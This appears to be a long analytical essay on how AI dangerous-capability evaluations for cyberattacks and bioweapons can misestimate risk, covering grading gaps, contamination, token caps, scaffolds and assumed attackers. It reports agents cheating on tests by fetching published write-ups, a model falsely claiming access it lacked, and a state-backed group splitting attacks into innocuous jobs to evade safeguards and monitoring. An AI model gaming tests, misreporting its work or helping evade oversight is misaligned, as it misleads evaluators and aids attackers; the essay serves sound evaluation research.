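In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers, the people who decide what code a project accepts, judged 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source software. They also judged 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who had written the code. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for their strictness. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automatic scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

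The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore treats the gap as a warning about how people interpret the scores, and thinks better prompts could close much of it.

This gap should be smaller for hacking. Many of the rejected solutions worked but had poor style, and an exploit that reads the protected file succeeds even if its code is ugly. Other rejected solutions did not fix the problem or broke something else, and the automatic tests missed it. That kind of error matters for any dangerous capability scored by a program or checklist. In the laboratory trial of novices, for example, loose marking of the planning stage of DNA assembly would have passed nearly twice as many people as had a workable plan.

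Automatic marking is one of several ways test tasks are tidier than real work. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls its tasks "cleaner" than most jobs, which are less well specified and involve other people. METR rated its tasks for "messiness" and found that agents did much worse on the messier ones. But agents improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, according to chrisg777's notes on the study in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the unrealistic tasks make even METR's stricter figures, based on an 80% success rate, easy to overinterpret.

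The mix of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and the type of task that is common at a given length strongly influences the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction, so an estimate of ten hours could mean five or twenty. Switching to another kind of work can change the estimate far more. In a follow-up, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

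### When the usual strategy fails

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to changing only one. It studies agents that work through a computer's command line, on tasks ranging from file processing to machine learning.

They began with a successful attempt at a task and used a model to list the unstated assumptions behind it, such as that the agent could save files in a certain folder. They then changed the environment to break one assumption, perhaps by making the folder read-only. They kept the instructions and marking the same and didn't tell the agent about the change. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 had solved it at least once. The last check ensures that every task has a solution, which avoids the problem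 with FrontierCyber's denominator.

Seven models made five attempts at each of 345 pairs of tasks from three sources. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the easiest set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the next, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the hardest.

On the easiest set, some models also changed places:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
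| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini was second on the original tasks but well behind the other three on the changed ones.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version whose instructions disclosed the change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the loss came from having to discover what was wrong, which took more than noticing that something had changed. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 78% and Grok-4.20 in only 47%. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

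The 31-point drop is probably larger than an ordinary change of surroundings would cause, because Singh and colleagues chose changes that would defeat the old solution, and most differences between two real computers would not. Building the tasks around GPT-5.5's own attempts may also have inflated that model's score, since it had to solve each one at least once. Still, the result is more relevant to hacking than the paper's subject suggests. A capture-the-flag task usually rewards the standard attack on a known kind of flaw, while the wholesaler's server may have an odd configuration that makes that attack fail.

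### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model saw the answers in training or can look them up during the test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report a clear case from Dante, a commercial training network with 15 machines and 27 flags. A single agent captured 14 flags, and so did a group of agents working separately. A team of agents that could talk to one another captured 19. When the researchers read the logs, they found that the team had fetched public write-ups of the exercise, and they could verify only 14 of its flags as the result of real exploitation.

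The write-ups had raised the score from 52% of the flags to 70%. They had also made scaffolds that use teamwork appear better, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers discounted the five flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then told the agents not to cheat. This reduced the cheating, but they recommend cutting off network access or automatically tracing where each answer came from. In METR's study of 18 software tasks, several agents also found the human developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

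Looking things up can be realistic, since real attackers read about published flaws and download code that exploits them. But no published guide exists for breaking into the furniture wholesaler's network. An evaluator could therefore reasonably let a model read about a flaw in a common product but block access to a walkthrough of the test network.

A model's memory is harder to control than its internet access. Irregular notes that a model can use both reasoning and recall to succeed on a task with a documented flaw, and that the score does not show how much each contributed. Irregular therefore builds its multi-stage scenarios from scratch and keeps them private. FrontierCyber avoids the problem for flaws nobody has found yet, but only until someone publishes them. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and badly designed tests had weakened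 the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

Contamination does not always have a visible effect. About 15% of METR's time-horizon tasks are public, and METR finds that models typically perform about as well on the private ones.

### When narrow tasks are good enough

Defenders of narrow tasks can reply, with some justification, that these tasks track progress well enough and allow far more runs. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its hardest isolated tasks until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. That rise was a useful warning because it came several months before any model finished The Last Ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) also found that its trend held when the tasks changed, with time horizons doubling every 196 days on both the old suite and a revised one. Some agreement was inevitable, though, because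 the two trends share the same estimates for the three oldest models.

The argument about runs is weaker because more runs reduce only random error. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, 20 runs give a 95% margin of error of about 21 points, and 500 runs give about 4. The 24-point gap between automatic marking and the maintainers' decisions would remain however many runs were done, and it is larger than the margin of error from 20 runs of a realistic test.

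Narrow tasks are on firmer ground when the aim is to compare models. Suppose realism divides each model's odds of success by some factor $k$. If models A and B have odds $o_A$ and $o_B$ on the narrow tasks, A stays ahead of B as long as

$$\frac{o_A}{o_B} > \frac{k_A}{k_B}$$

Even if realism lowers one model's odds more than the other's, their order stays the same if they start far enough apart. On the easiest set in Singh and colleagues' study, the change divided DeepSeek-V4-Flash's odds by 2.9 and GPT-5.4-mini's by 10.6, a ratio of 3.6. GPT-5.4-mini's odds had been only twice DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on the original tasks, so it fell behind. GPT-5.5's odds had been 18 times Mistral-Large-3's, and no plausible difference in $k$ would have reversed their order.

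Of the 63 pairs of models across the three sets, 57 kept their order. In the six pairs that reversed, the two models had scored less than 10 points apart on the original tasks. This suggests that a narrow test can usually rank two models correctly when their scores are far apart and neither is near the ceiling. It is unreliable when the scores are close, as they often are among leading models.

Saturation limits even this use. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite as nearly saturated within weeks of its release. Irregular thinks controlled benchmarks can still confirm that a model has reached a given level, compare smaller models and measure specific skills, but are poor at finding the upper limit of the strongest models' abilities.

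Narrow tasks mislead most when a decision depends on a model's absolute score. A company that restricted any model scoring above 50% would restrict both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra if it used Irregular's isolated vulnerability tasks, only GPT-6 Astra if it used the multi-stage scenarios, and neither if it used the real products. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three.

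## How much do tools, tokens and time change the estimate?

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, Help Net Security reports. AISI's standard cap for its narrow cyber tasks is 2.5 million, about a thirtieth of that. Even the fastest run cost about \$50, which would buy roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. With AISI's cap, the model would almost certainly have failed all 12 runs instead of succeeding in all 12, on the same network and with the same goal.

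Allowing more attempts or more time, or changing the tools or scaffold, can also raise the same model's success rate. These effects vary a lot by task, and some are much smaller than one might expect.

### What a time horizon measures

AISI tracks progress on its narrow tasks with METR's time horizon measure, but requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works.

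To estimate it, AISI first gives every task an expert time. It timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then runs the models and fits a curve to their success rates, which generally fall as tasks get longer. One common form of the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the expert's time, $h_{50}$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then $h_{50}/4^{1/\beta}$, or a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

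AISI keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. The formula shows why AISI calls horizons "impossible to calculate" without the cap. A curve can be located only if the model fails at something. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with the cap, and GPT-5.5 did so once AISI lifted the cap for the one task it had sometimes failed. For a model that never fails, a horizon of 200 hours fits the data as well as one of 20. METR has the same difficulty with its software tasks and calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

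So the cap also makes an easy test harder. Some of the resulting failures occur because the model doesn't finish in time, and these are weak evidence of whether it could do the task.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14, and one other recent model's from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. To get a figure at the higher cap, AISI used a penalised fit, which keeps an estimate finite when failures are rare. If the longest task was still 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is longer than any task AISI tested, so it is best read as "much longer than 2 hours".

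The token cap also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI estimated in February that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. Leaving any single model out of the February estimate changes it less, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

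A fixed token cap hurts performance most on long tasks because they need the most tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, its 20-hour range, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI therefore allows up to 100 million tokens on its ranges. In April, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. Two months later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, also from AISI, found that its newer checkpoint had nearly levelled off at a high but not perfect score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score. Three of the five models tested were still improving, so even 100 million tokens gives only a lower bound on what some models can do.

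### What extra tokens buy

On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. Doubling again from 50 million takes another 50 million tokens, compared with 2 million for the first doubling, for the same gain. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

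Tasks outside cybersecurity respond differently to a larger budget. The June study ran six models on five benchmarks of such tasks, first with the usual published budget and then with a larger one. The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
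| Research mathematics (FrontierMath) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Software changes (SWE-Bench Pro) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the limit, which was only 37% above the usual budget. The study still counts TerminalBench among the benchmarks with little left to gain from a larger budget. HealthBench does fit that description, since a budget 600 times as large hardly changed the score.

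AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. This makes it hard to say how much larger budgets would help in biology. An agent can't check its answer to a question about a failed virology experiment this way, but the same is true of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where scores still rose with more tokens.

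Software also provides counter-evidence. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. That model came out in November 2025, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so a small cap tends to hide part of the gap between older and newer models as well as lowering scores.

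### Twenty tries at five percent

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model succeeds on $p = 5\%$ of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k = 20$ independent attempts is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A company that restricts models scoring above 50% would restrict this model if it scored sets of twenty attempts, but not if it scored single attempts.

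Real attempts are not independent, mostly because a model tends to fail at the same tasks each time. METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed third half the time, its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would predict near-certain success on any task after twenty attempts. But it would solve only about two-thirds of the tasks, however often it tried.

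The same thing can happen when the average success rate is 5%. If the model has a 10% chance per attempt on half of the targets and no chance on the rest, twenty attempts at each target break 44% of them. If it always breaks the same 5% of targets and never the others, the extra nineteen attempts add nothing.

A live target may also change after a failed attack. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls an environment stateful if an attacker can't return it to its starting condition. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords. A program that attackers have copied to their own computer is not stateful, because they can attack it any number of times from the same start. Evaluators normally reset a range between runs, so each attempt on The Last Ones is a first attempt. Ten attempts are therefore a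 fair model of a criminal who tries ten similar companies once each, but a poor model of one who tries the same company ten times.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from failure. When Wei and colleagues had a model rewrite its own instructions after each failed attempt, it solved more tasks than when it simply started again the same number of times.

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long attempt or several short ones. In the June study, ten short attempts solved 61% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions and one long attempt solved 42%. On FrontierMath the scores were closer, at 65% and 63%, and the three newest models did better with one long attempt. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on other benchmarks. The systems kept improving, but late in the runs they improved no faster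 than they would have with independent fresh starts.

These comparisons count ten attempts as a success if any one of them is right, which assumes that somebody can tell which one is right. In hacking this is usually reasonable, because an attacker can see whether a stolen file opens. In biology, checking an answer might take weeks of lab work. The June study measured how much such feedback matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but 9 points when they did not. An evaluator who immediately tells a model whether its virology answers are correct is giving it feedback that a novice with a failed cell culture doesn't have.

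### What \$36 bought in 2025

Wei and colleagues wanted to know how far an attacker could improve an agent cheaply, without expert help or a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model that is now long out of date, and capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. They tested five forms of improvement:

- starting the task again several times
- allowing more rounds of action within one attempt
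- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successful attempts
- having the model redesign its scaffold

The budget was eight hours on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI, at a cost of under \$36. The original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. The best method, rewriting the instructions, raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of that gain came from giving the improved agent several attempts at each task, while the original agent had one.

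If the attacker gets only one attempt, the remaining methods are taking more rounds of action, training the model and redesigning the scaffold. These helped less for the same amount of computing time, since training and redesign both use some of it before the attack starts. Still, training on only 33 successful attempts improved the model on tasks it had not seen. More training on the same 33 made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

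The numbers are only of historical interest, but the argument still applies to open-weight models. Anyone can improve these models after release, so testing the released version can underestimate what an attacker will have a week later.

### Scaffolds, tools and teams

Scaffolds made a large difference in some earlier comparisons, such as the one between ARTEMIS and CyAgent on the university network. METR found no such effect on its software tasks when it compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamples of the results, which is nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's more elaborate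 scaffold, in only 14.5% of resamples.

METR suggests that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively, checking on the work as they go. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. A scaffold that suits interactive use may be the wrong one for an unattended test, and presumably vice versa.

How a scaffold handles long text clearly affects how much a larger token budget helps. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long attack produces far more than that. AISI's scaffold periodically replaces older text with a summary so the model can continue. Wei and colleagues' scaffold had no such feature for long runs, and they found that the text limit could hold the agent back when they allowed more rounds. An evaluator who raises the budget without addressing this limit might wrongly conclude that extra tokens don't help.

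Using several agents at once has so far added little. On Dante, the training network with 27 flags, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared a single agent, separate helpers and a team, as well as different models, in runs of about eight hours each.

| Model | Single agent | Separate helpers | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 6 | not reported |
| alias2-mini | not reported | not reported | 1 |

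The team's count leaves out the five flags it got from published solutions. The choice of model mattered far more than the arrangement of agents. Several agents can also use more tokens in eight hours than one can, so the lack of any gain is more striking. But these are the best results for each combination, from very few runs. Eight of the ten single-agent runs with Opus 4.5 ended early because of faults such as dropped connections, so its 8 flags may understate what it could do.

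The effect of individual tools is harder to judge because published tests rarely add or remove just one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents only on machines with standard attack software, and AISI ran Zero Energy only without internet access.

### Hours on the clock

A time limit can distort the estimate in the same way as a token cap. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, at least 6 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would still have succeeded, compared with at most 5 of GPT-6 Astra's 11. Many published tests are much shorter than a day. For example, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues allowed 60 minutes on one of their platforms.

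Hours are a less stable unit than tokens because a model's speed depends on which company runs it and how busy the servers are. For this reason, METR declines to publish how long its agents take. An attacker can also shorten the wait by running attempts in parallel. Twenty 15-hour attempts take 12.5 days one after another but only 15 hours in parallel, at the same cost.

### What budget is realistic?

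An attacker who wants money would presumably keep trying while the expected gain from another attempt exceeds its cost. If attempts are independent and each costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost per success is $c/p$. For example, \$10 attempts with a 5% chance of success cost an average of \$200 per success.

AISI and Irregular use cost per success to look for a sensible token budget. Cost per success starts high because very short runs almost never succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would want to stop near the lowest point, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at all should go well past it.

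A budget of 2.5 million tokens doesn't represent any plausible attacker on a target of this kind. It comes to about \$6 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which cost \$168. Few criminal groups that could profit from taking over a company would struggle to pay even GPT-6 Astra's median of \$429. Twenty attempts at that price would cost \$8,580.

Attackers face safeguards and monitoring as well as costs. AISI tested both models with their safeguards off, but the companies monitor the public versions, and a 15-hour attack produces a lot of activity they could notice. Low cost per solution matters most for an attacker who has got around the safeguards or who runs an open-weight model on rented machines.

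Cost also doesn't explain why an evaluator would stop at 2.5 million tokens. In March 2026, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about \$10 each and never cost more than \$60. At \$10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost \$3,550 per model.

### The case for a fixed cap

The better argument for a fixed cap is that it lets evaluators track progress by checking whether this year's model does more than last year's with the same resources. If AISI had tested old models with 2.5 million tokens and new ones with 100 million, nobody could say how much of the rise came from the models. Evaluators can't always rerun the old models with the higher cap, because companies withdraw them.

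Giving every model the same token cap still doesn't isolate skill. On AISI's narrow tasks, newer models need fewer tokens for the tasks they can solve, so part of the rise in horizons under the cap comes from more efficient token use. The capped estimate may be useful to a government concerned about cheap attacks, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a well-funded attacker won't keep to the cap.

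Evaluators can often get both figures from one set of runs. If they give every model a large budget and record the token count at each success, they can work out the score at any smaller cap by counting later successes as failures. The June study builds its curves this way and recommends comparing model generations at matched budgets across the whole range.

The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. That may not hold when the scaffold shows the agent how many tokens remain, as METR's did for Claude Code and Codex. An agent shown a budget of 100 million tokens may spend the first 10 million exploring. Cutting off its record at 2.5 million would then give a lower score than the agent would have achieved under a real cap of that size.

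## How much does the assumed attacker change the estimate?

Besides money for tokens, an attacker may have hacking skill, colleagues, a laboratory or a stolen password. An evaluator who leaves all of these out measures what the model does alone. AISI did this on Zero Energy, where the models received a goal and no further guidance. The two biology trials measured what novices do with a model. The British government's hackathons come fairly close to measuring what a skilled team does with one, although the participants were looking for weaknesses in order to fix them.

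Scores do not always rise from a model alone to a novice with AI to a skilled team with AI, because adding a novice can lower them. On most question sets in the on-screen biology trial, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with AI.

### Six attributes of an attacker

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, divides the attacker into six attributes, each with four or five tiers. (This is a different Zhang from the one who ran the on-screen trial.)

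| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | types prompts into existing products | extends what the field thinks possible | how hard testers work to draw out an ability, from better prompts to retraining the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | none | intuitive mastery | which steps testers complete or hint at beforehand |
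| Organisational capacity | one person or a handful | 100 people or more | how many people and sessions, and who does what |
| Operational infrastructure | what anyone can get | large permanent facilities | the equipment and software on offer |
| Financial capacity | under \$1,000 | over \$10 million | the budget of the test |
| Time horizon | under a day | over six months | the length of the test, including time to get used to it |

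Prior knowledge is the least obvious of these to build into a test. If the assumed attacker is a microbiologist, a model shouldn't fail for lack of knowledge that a microbiologist would supply. Zhang suggests giving the model completed versions of the subtasks such a person could already do. The hints that Lin and colleagues gave their agent on the university network worked similarly. An operator who knew where to look would have got more out of the agent than its score reflects, though some of the gain from the hints may have come from trying again.

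The money tiers are based on what past attackers spent. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than \$50,000 in 2026 dollars. The September 11 attacks cost about \$900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about \$69 million. The \$8,580 cost of twenty GPT-6 Astra attempts at Zero Energy would fall in the second-lowest tier.

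Zhang describes two hypothetical attackers. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for months with little money and a shared university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that is skilled with AI and moderately funded, but knows little about its targets and wants to be paid within a week. To assess how much a model would help the researcher, Zhang would recruit people with doctorates and give them planning tasks. For the group, he would run several sessions and see whether the model speeds up research on targets. An evaluator who described both attackers only as "moderately capable" might use the same test for each.

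The tiers are hard to apply, and two companies could easily grade the same attacker differently. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which matches the lowest tier, but Zhang's profile uses the second, which is for people who run their own models. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but the profile puts it in a tier for attackers who control their own.

The six attributes also allow 12,500 combinations, and nobody can test more than a few. Zhang proposes that developers choose an attacker and record their choice before the test, much as medical researchers register a trial. That would at least stop developers from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the score.

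### How developers describe the attacker

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to specify the threat actor in their scenarios, but many don't. Zhang read the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by April 2026. At least three describe no attacker, and five describe none for cyberattacks. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Magic, an AI company, is unusually specific. It assumes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and \$1 million of computing.

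Several of these companies also promise to test a model as hard as an attacker would. OpenAI, for instance, aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Outsiders can't check this promise without knowing which threat actors the company means.

The three leading American developers set their thresholds for biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

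| Company | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, in making and using known types of weapon | a well-resourced team can make a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI | meaningful help for "novices" with a basic relevant technical background in creating known threats | an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a regulated or new one with no human help |
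| Google | help for low- to medium-resourced actors that risks significant harm | help for the same actors that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework.

The same trial result could trigger the strictest response at one company and none at another. Suppose a trial found that six postdoctoral researchers with \$5 million could use a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, but undergraduates could not. The result would cross OpenAI's upper threshold. It would also cross Anthropic's if the team would otherwise have needed one of the few hundred leading specialists and the pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19. It would cross neither of Google's thresholds unless \$5 million counts as "medium" resources,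 a term Google doesn't define.

The lower thresholds are more alike, but the available evidence doesn't match them exactly. The ten people who answered most of the questions in the on-screen trial had less technical background than the novices Anthropic and OpenAI describe, so their gains are only indirect evidence of how much someone with a biology degree would gain.

Companies also differ in what they assume the attacker could use instead of the model. OpenAI's lower threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google's thresholds compare it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's upper threshold assumes the attacker already has the best models of 2023. A trial that compares a new model with a recent rival, as Reflection's did with Beam and Kimi K3, uses a different baseline from all of these.

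A company can also move its threshold by changing the assumed attacker. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By April 2026, according to Zhang, its policy referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The July 2026 version specifies a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it wants teams that would be realistic for real attackers. That aim is sensible, but a model could end up on the other side of the threshold without having changed.

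### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

Neither OpenAI nor Google names an attacker in its threshold for cyberattacks, and Zhang found none in Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can automate. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeated in August that one route to the Critical level requires a model to work "without human intervention".

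When OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level, it described the ability as working "without a person guiding each step". This may just be plainer wording, but it's a weaker condition than the first description, because a model that needs a person's help twice during an attack would still meet it. An evaluator has to know which condition applies before deciding whether a human operator can take part.

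Leaving the attacker out of the estimate makes sense if the model can carry out the attack without human help, because then anyone who can type an instruction and get past the safeguards can launch it. It makes less sense for a model just short of that point, which could fail every unassisted test and still be very useful to a professional hacker.

### Who has been compared with whom

CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Even a small version, with only novices and experts, needs four groups of people plus the model alone. Four studies that this discussion has already drawn on each cover part of it:

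| Study | Novices | Novices with AI | Experts | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology on screen | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Biology at the bench | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| University network | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| AISI's cloud platform | no | no | no | yes | yes |

None of the four studies compares experts with and without AI on the same tasks, so none measures how much AI helps experts. In the on-screen trial, novices with AI slightly outscored unaided experts on virology questions. This doesn't show that AI has made expertise unimportant, because the trial didn't test experts with AI. Such experts might have scored far higher than either group, because they would ask better questions and notice wrong answers, or they might have gained little.

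AISI's cloud test is the only one of the four in which a model worked both alone and with an expert steering it. In both setups, the model found the serious weakness that AISI hadn't known about. That suggests the model could do much of the work by itself, but one weakness on one platform is too little evidence to measure what the expert added.

CSIS also describes a project in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, of which 16 worked. The project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so it provides almost no evidence of what a novice could do. It also had no comparison team working without the models, so the result shows what such a team can achieve with them, but not how much the models contributed.

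### What a state-backed group added

The best-known case of a resourced group using AI is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

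People chose the targets and set rough limits, and software they had built around the model let it carry out most of each intrusion. The model often reported access it didn't have or presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check its claims, which slowed the campaign.

If the AI's share is a share of working hours, people did 10% to 20% of the work. The same staff could then run about

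$$\frac{1}{0.2} = 5 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

times as many operations as they could by hand. The true gain was probably smaller, because building the software and checking false claims took time that an ordinary attack wouldn't need. The estimate certainly doesn't mean that the model would have got 80% to 90% of the way without the group. A model that believes it has a working password when it doesn't can waste the rest of its run, and a person can find out in a minute.

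So a test of that model alone would have underestimated what the group could do with it, and a test with novices probably would have too. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, and its main contribution was the software that connected them to the model. It also split the campaign into small jobs that each looked like routine security work, so that the model's safeguards and Anthropic's monitoring were less likely to catch it. The model would more likely have refused a beginner who asked outright for help with a break-in.

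The campaign is weak evidence about uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI. The campaign is also old, and models have since become more autonomous. Irregular wrote at the time that they still relied on people to set goals, coordinate and correct errors, but a year later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy when given only a goal. Skilled operators probably do a much smaller share of the hacking now, though somebody still has to choose the victim and use what the model steals.

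### The strongest attacker or the likeliest one?

One view is that evaluators should simulate the strongest plausible attacker, to put an upper bound on the risk. More skill and money seldom make an attacker less capable, so if a well-funded team of experts can't cause the harm with a model's help, a student almost certainly can't either. Google gives a related warning that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because they stay available permanently and somebody capable is likely to try to misuse them eventually.

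Assuming a strong attacker gives a useful bound only when that attacker fails. Zhang recounts that, in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An evaluator who reaches that same conclusion about every new model learns little about any of them.

There is a less obvious problem. The strongest attacker gives an upper bound on *success*, but not on *uplift*, because a strong attacker may not need the model. In this invented example, a model multiplies every attacker's odds of success in a cyberattack by four:

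| Attacker | Success without the model | Success with it | Attempts a year | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 1,000 | \$100,000 | \$3 million |
| Criminal group | 30% | 63% | 50 | \$10 million | \$166 million |
| State programme | 90% | 97% | 2 | \$1 billion | \$146 million |

The last column multiplies attempts by uplift by loss:

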